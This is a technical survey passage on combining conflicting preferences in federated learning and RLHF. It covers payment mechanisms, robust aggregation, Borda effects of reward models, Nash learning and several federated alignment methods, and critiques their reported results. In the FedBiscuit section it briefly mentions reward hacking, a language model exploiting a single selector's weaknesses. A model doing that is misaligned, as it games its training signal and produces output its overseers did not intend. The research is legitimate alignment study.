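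The same paper shows when annotators can gain by exaggerating in ordinary RLHF. In its model, annotators choose their preferred option more consistently the more strongly they feel. They therefore gain by answering more consistently than their true preferences would suggest, and the more they exaggerate, the more they gain. If annotators always choose the option they prefer, their answers no longer reflect how strongly they feel, so they cannot exaggerate, and RLHF becomes one of the strategyproof voting rules. But this holds for a system that makes pairwise choices in roughly the same proportions as the annotators. If further training makes the system favour whichever of many answers scores highest, annotators can gain by ranking a rival answer last, as in the Borda example.

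### Charging for influence

Payments let a server keep the training objective it wants while making honest reporting each participant's best strategy. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups that share one language model. Each group submits a reward model and reports how many members it has, and the provider maximises the total reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the initial model. They prove that, without payments, a group can gain by misreporting under most conditions. For example, if a group's reward model gives every answer a positive score but the scores are not all equal, the group can always gain by understating its score for the answer it rates lowest.

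Their solution extends the VCG payment from auction theory, under which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. In the running example, B's presence moves t from 0.1 to 0.333 and increases the total loss of A1 and A2 by 0.109, so B pays that amount. The same calculation gives payments of 0.027 each for A1 and A2. If B claims to care only about the second objective, its regret falls to 0.16 but its payment rises to 0.18. The sum of the two is then 0.34, compared with 0.327 if B is honest.

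Each participant now does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, and the provider trains the same model it would have trained on true preferences. But B pays four times as much as A1, and the model is still further from B's ideal than from A1's. The calculation also assumes that a unit of loss is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If money mattered only half as much to B, lying would again be worthwhile. Sun and colleagues note that the method needs an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it does not work for the Nash product or for maximising the lowest reward.

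Computing the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest replacing these runs with saved checkpoints, which weakens the guarantee, or with shortened runs, which can make some payments negative. They tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B with two groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other humorous ones, and on a similar conflict over summaries. To save computation, they chose among mixtures of already trained models. Groups gained by overstating their size or distorting their reward model, but the payments removed this advantage.

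Chakarov and colleagues' payment needs no extra training. In every round, client i pays

C (‖m_i‖² − the average of ‖m_j‖² over the other clients),

where m_i is the update it sends and C is a constant. Clients with longer updates thus pay those with shorter ones, and the server keeps nothing. For smooth, strongly convex losses, they prove that a client can gain very little by amplifying its updates or adding noise if everyone else is honest. In tests with three clients on handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare, the payments removed the gain from amplification, which was marginal on the tweets to begin with.

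This rule also penalizes honest minorities. At t = 0.333, B's honest gradient is twice as long as A1's, so B pays 0.65C per round and A1 and A2 receive 0.33C each. The theorem also assumes that clients never shrink their updates, since a client could otherwise send zeros and collect a payment.

A designer can also train a mechanism as a neural network and penalise it for the largest gain that any participant could get by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that the search for profitable lies can miss some, so a mechanism may seem truthful in training but fail against a participant who searches harder.

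### Honest minorities and manipulators

Security researchers use similar rules against "Byzantine" clients, which may send any update. The server might take the median of each parameter, average the updates after dropping the extremes (trimmed mean), or use the update closest to its neighbours (Krum). In the running example, all three rules give t = 0.1, because they treat B's honest updates like an attack. The scaling in FedMGDA+ also makes amplification useless. But if the server then weights the clients equally, t again ends at 0.1, because two clients pull it one way and one pulls it the other.

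A median can even discard everyone's preferences. Suppose three clients have ideals of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each parameter is zero, so the result is at a squared distance of 1 from every client's ideal. Averaging the ideals would reduce that distance to 0.67 for all three.

The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) says that distance-based defences assume that clients have similar data, so they do not suit federations where the data differ. *ProDiGy* (2025) adds that such differences make attackers harder to detect, because honest updates are further apart. Noise added for privacy may make this worse. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes how this noise can make honest updates about rare kinds of attack harder to tell from malicious ones. *LEAN* (2026), a method for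 federated fine-tuning, avoids the problem by assuming that all participants are honest.

One remedy is bucketing, in which the server averages small random groups of updates before applying the robust rule. Suppose a large federation has two clients like A1 for every client like B. The plain median is 0.1, but it rises to 0.45 with buckets of two and 0.333 with buckets of three. Bucketing restores influence to minorities but also gives more to attackers, because one malicious update can corrupt a bucket. If the median can withstand just under half of its inputs being malicious, it can withstand just under a quarter of clients being malicious with buckets of two, and just under a sixth with buckets of three. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) lists this loss of protection and the extra computation as drawbacks of such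 remedies. A related method, which mixes each update with its nearest neighbours, is known to improve robustness when attackers are a small enough fraction of the clients.

A server could instead filter out participants who contradict themselves, which would spare those whose preferences are unusual but consistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, which reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that many of the inconsistent answers never expressed a real preference. The filter would keep an honest B, but also one that exaggerated consistently.

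## Combining judgements learned from pairwise comparisons

In the running example, A1, A2 and B know their own weights. Few users of a language model could say whether they weight helpfulness at 0.7 or 0.8, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF infers what people want from such choices. If people disagree, fitting one reward model to all their choices already combines their preferences. FIRM, for example, starts from finished reward models, so this fitting happens before its clients begin training.

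### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual reward model gives each answer y to a prompt a score r(y). It assumes that a person prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict how often each is preferred. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, while an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Training the reward model minimises the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons, where r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

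The formula fits people who share one preference and sometimes choose at random. If 60% of choices favour x over y, the model scores x 0.41 points higher than y, whether everyone wavers between the two or 60% of people firmly prefer x and 40% firmly prefer y. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the method treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth.

### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

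Suppose we know exactly what share of people prefers each answer to each other answer, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Then the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score, which here means the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn competitor. This holds even if nobody's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which works out to

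Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over competitors z.

The model's predicted win rate for each answer thus equals the answer's real win rate. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all z. The equation becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)), with the same f for every answer. Since f increases with t, an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. The only extra condition is that the loss has a minimum at finite scores, which fails if, for example, everyone prefers one answer to all the rest.

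Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a shared model, but critics say it rewards bland answers.

Developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, assuming that the minority's votes are noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many competitors they beat in a majority vote, whether they win 51% of the votes or 99%.

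### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores depend on which competitors happen to be in the sample. Suppose three of five people prefer x to y and two prefer y to x. We add y′, a slightly clumsier wording of y that everyone ranks just below it. Three people now have the ranking x, y, y′ and two have y, y′, x. With two points for a first place and one for a second, y overtakes x:

| Answer | Borda points without y′ | Borda points with y′ | Majority wins with y′ |
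|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| y′ | – | 2 | 0 |

Nobody has changed their mind about x and y, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three answers scores y 0.31 points higher than x and predicts that 58% of people prefer y, when only 40% do. Further training can magnify this gap. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. With β = 10, a lead of 0.31 makes y about 21 times as likely as x if they were equally likely before.

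Language models often produce paraphrases, so the number of versions of an answer in the data may reflect the sampling more than what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. If x gets a weight of 1/2 and two paraphrases of another answer, y and y′, get 1/4 each, small rewordings should no longer matter much.

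In this example, though, the remedy still ranks y above x, with weighted Borda scores of 0.575 and 0.55, counting an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. The guarantee assumes that people are split almost evenly between nearly identical answers, but here all five prefer y to y′. Small but consistent preferences, such as a dislike of clumsy wording, are enough to violate that assumption.

Copeland's rule picks x here, but duplicates can affect it too. In the cycle among models X, Y and Z, each model beats one other, so all three tie. If we add a copy of X that everyone ranks just below the original, X and Z each beat two models. Y still beats one, so it drops out of the tie.

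### When a reward model overrules everyone

A real reward model cannot score each answer independently, because it uses the same parameters to score all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that such a model can rank y above y′ even when everyone prefers y′.

Here is a case with two features, detail and politeness. Everyone likes politeness a little, 60% of people like detail and 40% dislike it. Four answers have these features:

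| Answer | Detail | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 0 |
| P | 3 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | −1 |
| Q′ | 1 | −0.99 |

If detail matters much more to people than politeness, 60% in each case prefer P to Q, Q to O and P to O. The best fit therefore puts Q about halfway between O and P. Q's detail alone would put it only a third of the way up, so the model makes up the difference by rewarding rudeness, with a weight of about −0.1 on politeness. As a result, it ranks Q above Q′, even though everyone prefers Q′.

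The model has every comparison, and each person's preference can be written as a weighted sum of the two features, so more data would not help. An unrestricted reward model would have ranked the pair correctly. A federation that fits one small reward model to many clients should therefore test it on pairs that all the clients agree about.

### What a single comparison leaves out

Comparisons also give little information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of people value y one unit more than y′, while 30% value y′ four units more than y. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, y wins 52% of comparisons, even though people value y half a unit less than y′ on average. A population in which everyone very slightly prefers y would produce the same 52%, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two cases, although y is the right choice only in the second.

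Egalitarian rules are even harder to apply. If half the people firmly prefer y and half firmly prefer y′, asking each person to choose once gives the same even split as if everyone were indifferent. Asking each person twice would help, because people with firm preferences repeat their answers more often than indifferent people do. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. Other approaches are to have people pick the best of three answers, or to measure how long they take to choose.

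A federation has an advantage over a pooled dataset that doesn't identify clients, because it keeps each client's comparisons together. The server could request statistics on how often a client's choices agree with each other, which it can't recover from the pooled data.

### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much welfare can be lost because this information is missing. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. A distortion of 4 means that people might get only a quarter of the best achievable average reward.

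In this model, each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η(r(y) − r(y′))), where η describes how decisive people are. At η = 10, someone whose reward for y is 0.1 higher than for y′ picks y 73% of the time, and someone whose reward is 0.5 higher picks it 99% of the time.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives these bounds for large η, when each person supplies one comparison:

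- Every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 for some population.
- RLHF without the penalty for leaving the original model has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most a constant times η².
- Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of at most about η/2, so no method has a better guarantee.

More decisive people make the problem worse, because someone who always picks their favourite gives the same answer whether they care a little or a lot.

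### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning drops the reward model. It looks for a policy whose answers do as well as possible in direct comparisons against the answers of any rival policy:

max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. For a single prompt, the solution is called a maximal lottery. In the cycle among X, Y and Z, it picks each model a third of the time, and then no rival can expect to win more than half the comparisons. A language model approaches this solution by self-play, competing against answers from its own earlier versions.

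If one answer beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it, so it picks x over y in the duplicate example and the majority's ideal, t = 0.1, in the running example. The guarantee on average reward does not protect a permanent minority. Adding an exact copy of an answer can't change the lottery, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is.

Here too, developers usually penalize moving away from the original model. According to Halpern and colleagues, Nash learning with this penalty keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the original.

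### PluralLLM: a shared predictor of opinions

In federated versions of RLHF, the comparisons or survey answers stay with the clients. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) have each group train a small network that takes a few of the group's survey answers as examples and estimates what share of the group would choose each option of a new question. The groups send these networks instead of their answers, and FedAvg combines the networks.

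The shared network adapts to whichever group's examples it receives, so it doesn't have to average the groups' opinions and can act as a reward model for many groups, including new ones. Srewa and colleagues tested it on international surveys by the Pew Research Center, training on 60% of the groups and evaluating on the rest. Its alignment score was about 4% higher than that of the same network trained centrally, and the two versions' scores were about equally even across groups.

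They also report that federated training converged 46% faster. This figure comes from comparing 634 communication rounds with 1,180 epochs of central training. But each group trained for six epochs per round, or 3,804 in total, more than three times as many as in central training. The extra training may also explain some of the 4%. The federated version did save communication, relative to sending an update after every epoch.

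### FedBis and FedBiscuit: a committee of judges

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, replace the reward model with a "binary selector", a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. This takes less memory to train than scoring both answers separately. Their basic method, FedBis, has three steps:

1. Clients train a selector on their own comparisons, and the server averages their versions as in FedAvg.
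2. The server generates pairs of answers to its own prompts and labels each pair with the selector's choice.
3. It trains the language model on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors instead of one. Every so often, each client tests all of them on some of its own comparisons and joins the group for the selector that best predicts its choices. The server keeps the groups equal in size by moving some clients to their next-best selector. The selectors then vote on each pair. Wu and colleagues hope this will handle differing preferences and stop the language model from exploiting the weaknesses of a single selector, a problem known as reward hacking.

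But the committee does not give minorities much influence. If one of three selectors represents clients like B and the other two represent clients like A1, B's side loses whenever the other two agree against it. The labels also don't record how close the vote was. A win in the committee also doesn't mean that most clients prefer the answer, as Wu and colleagues say. If each of three selectors follows the majority in its own group, an answer can win with bare majorities in two groups, or just over a third of all clients.

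The table shows how often a judging model preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones on a summarisation task, first for Gemma-2B and then for LLaMA-2-7B. Without this training, Gemma-2B won 67.3% of the time and LLaMA-2-7B won 76.8%.

| Selector | One selector (FedBis) | Three selectors | Five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7%, 89.6% | 78.5%, 83.3% | 74.0%, 82.0% |
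| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3%, 86.2% | 83.8%, 91.3% | 83.1%, 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.6%, 91.9% | 81.9%, 90.8% | 79.3%, 90.5% |

Both methods clearly improved on the starting models, but one selector beat the committee in four of the six comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that preferences differed little in this task because the people who labelled the summaries had met regularly to agree on standards. On a question-answering task, the best committee won five of six comparisons, but its lead never exceeded half a percentage point, and each result had a reported uncertainty of about 0.3 points.

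The question-answering data came from Reddit, with likes as the measure of preference. Wu and colleagues divided the questions among 200 clients by topic and gave no question to more than one client, so the clients never disagreed about the same pair of answers. The final evaluation also used a single judging model, so it measured general quality rather than whether each client got the kind of answer it preferred.

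### EGGROLL-IPO: one number per worker

Clients can send even less. Evolution strategies train a model by trying many small random changes to its parameters and moving towards those that score well. Each worker tests some changes and returns only their scores, since the server can recreate the changes from their random seeds. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues introduced EGGROLL in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, a version that makes this practical for large models by restricting the changes to a simple form.

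*EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the public train a shared model this way by contributing computing power and preferences. The simplest score would be +1 if the worker prefers the changed model's answer and −1 if not. Adding up these scores amounts to Borda scoring. The paper instead uses a score from online identity preference optimisation (IPO), which is meant to lead to the maximal lottery.

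This method worked better than the simple score with the same optimiser in three controlled experiments, which covered cyclic preferences, independence of irrelevant alternatives and convergence on whole sequences of text. The experiments show that the choice of score can change the voting rule, but they do not show how the method works with a large and divided public.

Lamerton and colleagues call the maximal lottery the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms. They must mean versions of the axioms restated for lotteries, since Arrow proved that no rule satisfies the originals.

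### Minimum, average, maximum or adaptive

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025) uses PluralLLM, developed by the same researchers, to compare rules for combining groups' rewards. They trained a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew surveys, with each country as a client. The server sends the model's answers to all countries, each country's predictor returns a reward, and the server combines the rewards into one number for PPO.

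In one task, the model predicted what share of people would choose each option, and in the other, it ranked the options by popularity. The prompt did not name a country, so the same answer had to serve every country.

The server used the lowest reward, the average, the highest or an adaptive combination. The adaptive rule keeps a running score h_g for each country and gives it a weight proportional to e^((1−h_g)/0.1), so a country whose score is 0.1 lower gets 2.7 times the weight. These weights enter the formula

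log[(1/N) Σ_g exp(α_g r_g)],

where N is the number of countries, α_g is country g's weight and r_g its reward. But if the countries' rewards are already similar enough, the server switches to a plain average.

It measures similarity with a fairness index. For each question, the index is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the countries' rewards divided by their mean. The server then averages the index over questions. Moderate differences in reward lower the index only slightly. For example, two countries with rewards of 0.8 and 1.0 have an index of 0.99.

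The next table shows results for the first task, measured by Wasserstein distance. This is how much probability we would have to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the target, so lower is better. Each cell gives the average distance across countries, then the distance for the worst-served country. The average was 0.10 before PPO.

| Reward used in training | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
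|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| KL divergence | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.05 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.07 |
| Borda | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| Exact ranking | 0.08, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.10 |

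Most differences between the rules are 0.01 or less. On this measure, the fairness index was 0.99 in every case but one, where it was 0.98. Srewa and colleagues write that their adaptive rule consistently achieves superior fairness and avoids the collapse in worst-group performance seen with the maximum. But the table shows no such collapse, and the maximum did at least as well as the adaptive rule for the worst-served country with five of the six rewards.

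A sign error may explain the results for the Wasserstein and KL rewards. The paper defines both as distances, so lower is better. If the server took the maximum without reversing the sign, it selected the worst-served country instead of the best-served one.

The adaptive rule probably worked as a plain average in the first two rows. It switches to one when the fairness index reaches 0.9, and the index was already 0.98 for Wasserstein distance and 0.97 for cosine similarity before PPO began. This would explain why the two methods have equal results in those rows. Srewa and colleagues still recommend these two rewards with the adaptive rule as the default.

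In the ranking task, the fairness index started below 0.9, so the adaptive rule could take effect. The table gives the fairness index, the average score and the score of the worst-served country, all measured by the Borda reward, where higher is better. This reward gives credit for each option in exactly the right place, with more credit for the top places, so despite its name it is not the Borda score of the theorem. Before PPO, the figures were 0.87, 0.50 and 0.41.

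| Reward used in training | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.81, 0.47, 0.42 | 0.81, 0.46, 0.41 | 0.82, 0.48, 0.40 | 0.88, 0.53, 0.44 |
| Borda | 0.95, 0.61, 0.45 | 0.91, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.92, 0.58, 0.47 | 0.92, 0.54, 0.45 |
| Exact ranking | 0.89, 0.53, 0.42 | 0.83, 0.49, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.91, 0.54, 0.44 |

With the Borda reward, the adaptive rule had the highest fairness index and the highest average. Its worst-served country scored 0.45, compared with 0.47 under plain averaging. Srewa and colleagues give this worst-group score as 0.61 and call it the best, but 0.61 is the average in their table. They make the same mistake with the exact-ranking reward, giving the worst-group score as 0.53 when the table has 0.42. With the other two rewards, the maximum beat the adaptive rule on all three measures.

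The fairness index can rise while the worst-served country falls further behind, because the index compares countries one question at a time. A country that is slightly behind on every question barely lowers the index. The minimum rule, which is supposed to protect the worst-off, gave the lowest worst-group score with two of the three rewards. The adaptive rule's average of 0.61 is higher than the 0.58 reached by the rule meant to maximise the average. As with PropFair and FedAvg, this suggests that the rules differ in how well they train, so the results are weak evidence about the merits of the goals.

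### The 2026 follow-up

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, April 2026) raised the threshold for switching to a plain average from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the adaptive rule stays active for most of training. It also tested three language models, added a survey of opinions in the United States with demographic groups as clients, and dropped the maximum from the comparison.

The adaptive rule had the highest average score and the highest worst-group score for all three models when predicting opinions by country. For Gemma, these were 0.861 and 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. Across all the tests, the rule improved worst-group scores by up to 28% compared with plain averaging.

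The minimum rule still scored higher than the adaptive rule in some cases. On the US survey, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 0.823 with the minimum rule and 0.780 with the adaptive rule. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the options on that survey, the minimum rule had a slightly better worst-group score (0.294 compared with 0.285) but a much lower average (0.434 compared with 0.499).

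### What multiple-choice surveys can show about conflicting values

These tests contain less conflict than one might expect from a survey of many countries. With the Wasserstein reward and plain averaging, the worst-served country was on average only 0.06 away from the model's predictions, where 1 is the largest possible distance. Two countries can't be further from each other than the sum of their distances from the same prediction. So if all countries were scored on the same questions, no two differed by more than about 0.12 on average. Srewa and colleagues also say the Pew data may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

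The rules would differ much more on a divisive question. Suppose 90% of people in one country would answer yes and 10% in another. Every prediction from 10% to 90% has the same average distance of 0.4, so the average rule ranks them equally. The minimum rule picks 50%, and the maximum rule picks 10% or 90%.

The countries' real answers may be further apart than 0.12, because the targets come from PluralLLM and not directly from the surveys. Many countries answered only some of the questions, and PluralLLM predicts the missing answers. If it smooths out unusual opinions, every rule looks fairer than it is. Scoring the trained models against survey answers withheld from PluralLLM would test this.

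Predicting opinions is also different from acting on them. A model can correctly report that half of a country opposes something without taking a side, but someone who asks it for advice needs an answer, and people who disagree may want different answers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, observe that research often conflates how a model should behave, whose preferences it should reflect and what would count as evidence of success. A good match with survey results is evidence that a model can represent a range of opinions, but not that people on both sides would accept its advice.

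Comparisons between written answers are closer to the real problem, as long as the answers differ in ways that people disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that methods learn differing preferences much better when the candidate answers are deliberately varied. The paper comes with 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. If each country is treated as a client, such data could show how the minimum, average and adaptive rules behave when clients want different answers to the same question.

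## One model, a few models or one for each participant

Welfare functions and voting rules pick one model for everyone to share. If clients can use different models, much of the conflict disappears. In the running example, two models are enough to eliminate all regret, with A1 and A2 using t = 0.1 and B using t = 0.8.

The drawback of using more models is that each learns from fewer examples. Suppose a client training alone has so little data that it misses its ideal by a random error with mean zero and variance v. Regret is the squared distance from the ideal, so the client's expected regret is v. If the clients' errors are independent, averaging k of their models divides the variance by k.

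| Arrangement | Expected regret of A1 and of A2 | Expected regret of B |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate models | v | v |
| One model for A1 and A2, another for B | v/2 | v |
| One shared model | 0.054 + v/3 | 0.218 + v/3 |

With two models, B gets twice as much noise as the others because nobody shares its preferences. Both groups still prefer two models to one unless v exceeds 0.327. At that threshold the typical error is 0.57, which is large given that the ideals are only 0.7 apart.

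Sharing helps more in a real network, because clients agree about much of what it has to learn. A language model must learn grammar whether its user wants bold answers or cautious ones. In a 2026 experiment, Yang and colleagues gave each of 15 clients 20 examples of preference feedback. The clients' models reached a hypervolume of 0.820 when personalised from a jointly trained starting point, compared with 0.728 when each client trained alone.

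Clients who differ only in their weights could, in principle, have separate models and still train each one on everyone's data. A1 and A2 could help train B's model by minimising B's weighted sum on their own data, as the clients in MOFL/D do for every weight vector. But this takes a lot of computation, and B would have to reveal its weights.

### FedPref: grouping clients by their updates

FedPref, the algorithm of Hartmann and colleagues, keeps the weights private and uses the clients' updates to estimate who can help whom. All clients start in one cluster, and each round goes like this:

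1. Each client trains its own model on its own weighted sum and sends the result to the server.
2. The server subtracts the cluster's previous mean model from each client's model to get that client's update.
3. In every layer of the network, the server keeps only the largest entries of each update and sets the rest to zero. It then measures the similarity of two clients as the cosine of the angle between their trimmed updates, averaged over the layers. This is 1 for updates in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.
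4. If the cluster's mean model has almost stopped moving, the server splits the cluster in two, keeping clients with similar updates together.
5. Within each cluster, every client receives its own weighted average of the members' models. Client j's weight in client i's average is proportional to (sim_ij − s)/(1 − s), or zero if the similarity is below a threshold s.

The averaged model may stop changing because every client has finished learning, or because the clients' updates point in opposite directions and cancel out. In the second case, the clients no longer benefit from training a shared model.

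Suppose the running example starts at t = 0 with s = −1. All three updates point upwards at first, so the server averages them equally. Once t passes 0.1, the updates from A1 and A2 point downwards while B's still points upwards. Their similarity to B falls to −1, so they and B get no weight in each other's averages. The models then separate and end at 0.1 and 0.8, even if the server never splits the cluster.

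Hartmann and colleagues tested FedPref on five simulated control problems, with 20 clients on four of them and 10 on the fifth, a running robot. The table gives the clients' average weighted reward when their preferences were spread evenly over all possible weights. Clustered federated learning (CFL) also splits clients into groups, but trains only one model per group. In the fine-tuned variant of FedPref, clients finish with a round of local training instead of averaging.

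| Method | Lunar Lander | Lander, continuous controls | Deep-Sea Treasure | Deterministic Minecart | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 18.49 | 22.49 | 0.68 | −1.70 | 2,266 |
| FedAvg | −55.64 | 28.04 | −17.87 | −6.77 | 1,952 |
| CFL | −94.06 | 25.97 | −34.62 | −2.74 | 2,831 |
| FedPref with fine-tuning | 29.47 | 36.52 | 2.78 | −2.21 | 3,168 |
| FedPref without fine-tuning | 29.26 | 45.28 | 2.26 | −2.35 | 3,045 |

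FedPref did best on four problems, but on Deterministic Minecart no federated method beat training each client alone. That problem has few good solutions and they lie far apart, so clients with different weights gain little from training together. CFL tended to leave most clients in one large cluster with a single model, and on some problems it never split them.

A single shared model did much better when participants had similar preferences. FedAvg's score on Lunar Lander rose from −55.64 with evenly spread weights to 31.53 with similar ones, though FedPref scored higher, at 38.90. With similar weights, FedAvg scored best on Deterministic Minecart, and FedProx, a variant that keeps local models close to the shared one, narrowly scored best on the version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls.

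FedPref combines clustering with weighted averaging, which doesn't always improve results. On Deep-Sea Treasure with random weights, the combination reached 4.41, while clustering alone scored at most 0.95 and weighted averaging alone at most −21.83. But on Deterministic Minecart, clustering alone did better than the full algorithm. The best threshold s was below zero on every problem, so clients gained even from models whose updates pointed in rather different directions.

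### Measuring a group of models

A high average reward can hide the problem that led Hartmann and colleagues to develop FedPref, where clients with different weights all get the same compromise. They therefore also treated the clients' models as a set of trade-offs and measured the set in four ways:

- Hypervolume, which rises when the models get better or cover more of the front.
- Cardinality, the number of models that no other model in the set dominates.
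- Inverted generational distance, which measures how far the set is from the best front found in any of the experiments.
- Sparsity, which measures the gaps between neighbouring models on the front.

Deep-Sea Treasure has ten optimal outcomes. With evenly spread preferences, FedPref's 20 clients found eight of them on average, while CFL found 1.2 and FedAvg one. On Lunar Lander, FedPref's hypervolume was 17% higher than that of clients training alone, so working together did not reduce the variety of trade-offs there. On the running robot, when clients had similar preferences, those training alone had a slightly higher hypervolume than FedPref.

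Sparsity is misleading by itself, because a federation that finds only one trade-off has no gaps and gets a perfect score of zero. None of the four measures depends on which client uses which model. If A1 and A2 received t = 0.8 and B received t = 0.1, all four would stay the same, although every client would have a regret of 0.49. The measures are therefore useful only alongside the clients' own weighted scores.

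### FedFew: a few models for many clients

A federation with a million phones can't maintain a million models on its server. FedFew, the 2026 algorithm of Guo and colleagues, trains K models for M clients, with K much smaller than M, and each client uses whichever has the lowest loss on its data. It starts from a set version of the Tchebycheff formula:

max_i λ_i (min_k L_i(θ_k) − z_i).

L_i(θ_k) is client i's loss under model k, λ_i is the client's priority, and z_i is a reference loss. The inner minimum picks each client's best model, and the outer maximum picks the worst-served client. Guo and colleagues set every λ_i to 1 and every z_i to 0, then smooth the minimum and maximum so that gradient descent works.

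In each round, every client trains all K models and returns K gradients and K losses. Traffic per client therefore grows with K but not with M. The server then updates model k with the sum of α_i w_ik ∇L_i(θ_k) over all clients, which uses two kinds of weight:

- The inner weight w_ik is proportional to e^(−L_i(θ_k)/μ) and sums to one over the models, so most of a client's influence goes to the model that suits it best.
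- The outer weight α_i is proportional to 1/Σ_k e^(−L_i(θ_k)/μ) and sums to one over the clients, so clients that no model serves well count for more.

With models at 0.1 and 0.8 and μ = 0.1, each client in the running example puts 99% of its inner weight on its own ideal. The outer weights are about 0.5 for B and 0.25 each for A1 and A2, because B's lowest possible loss is higher than theirs.

When every z_i is zero, the unsmoothed formula gives the same score wherever the first model lies between 0 and about 0.36, as long as the second is at 0.8, because B's loss can't go below 0.16. The smoothed formula gives a better score at 0.1, but the difference is slight when μ is small. If each z_i were client i's lowest possible loss, the formula would measure the worst regret, and only models at 0.1 and 0.8 would bring it to zero.

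### How much a few models can lose

Guo and colleagues bound the average gap between a client's loss under the best of the K models and its loss under its own ideal model:

average gap ≤ ((M − K)/M) · Δ + O(√(Kd/n)).

The first term is the coverage gap, where Δ is the largest increase in loss that any client would incur by using another client's ideal model. The second is the statistical error, where d measures the complexity of the models and n is the average number of examples per client. Adding models reduces the first term but increases the second.

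The coverage term arises because K clients can get their ideal models and lose nothing, while each of the other M − K loses at most Δ. In the running example, Δ is 0.49, so with two models the average gap is at most 0.49/3, or about 0.163. The true gap is zero, because A1 and A2 have the same ideal model.

The bound is weakest when a few models serve many clients, which is where FedFew is meant to be most useful. With three models for a thousand clients, the coverage term is 99.7% of Δ, so the guarantee is hardly better than if every client were given some other client's model. The statistical term doesn't shrink as more clients join, so the bound doesn't capture the benefit of pooling data. The proof also assumes that the models minimise the sum of the clients' losses, whereas FedFew trains them to reduce the worst loss.

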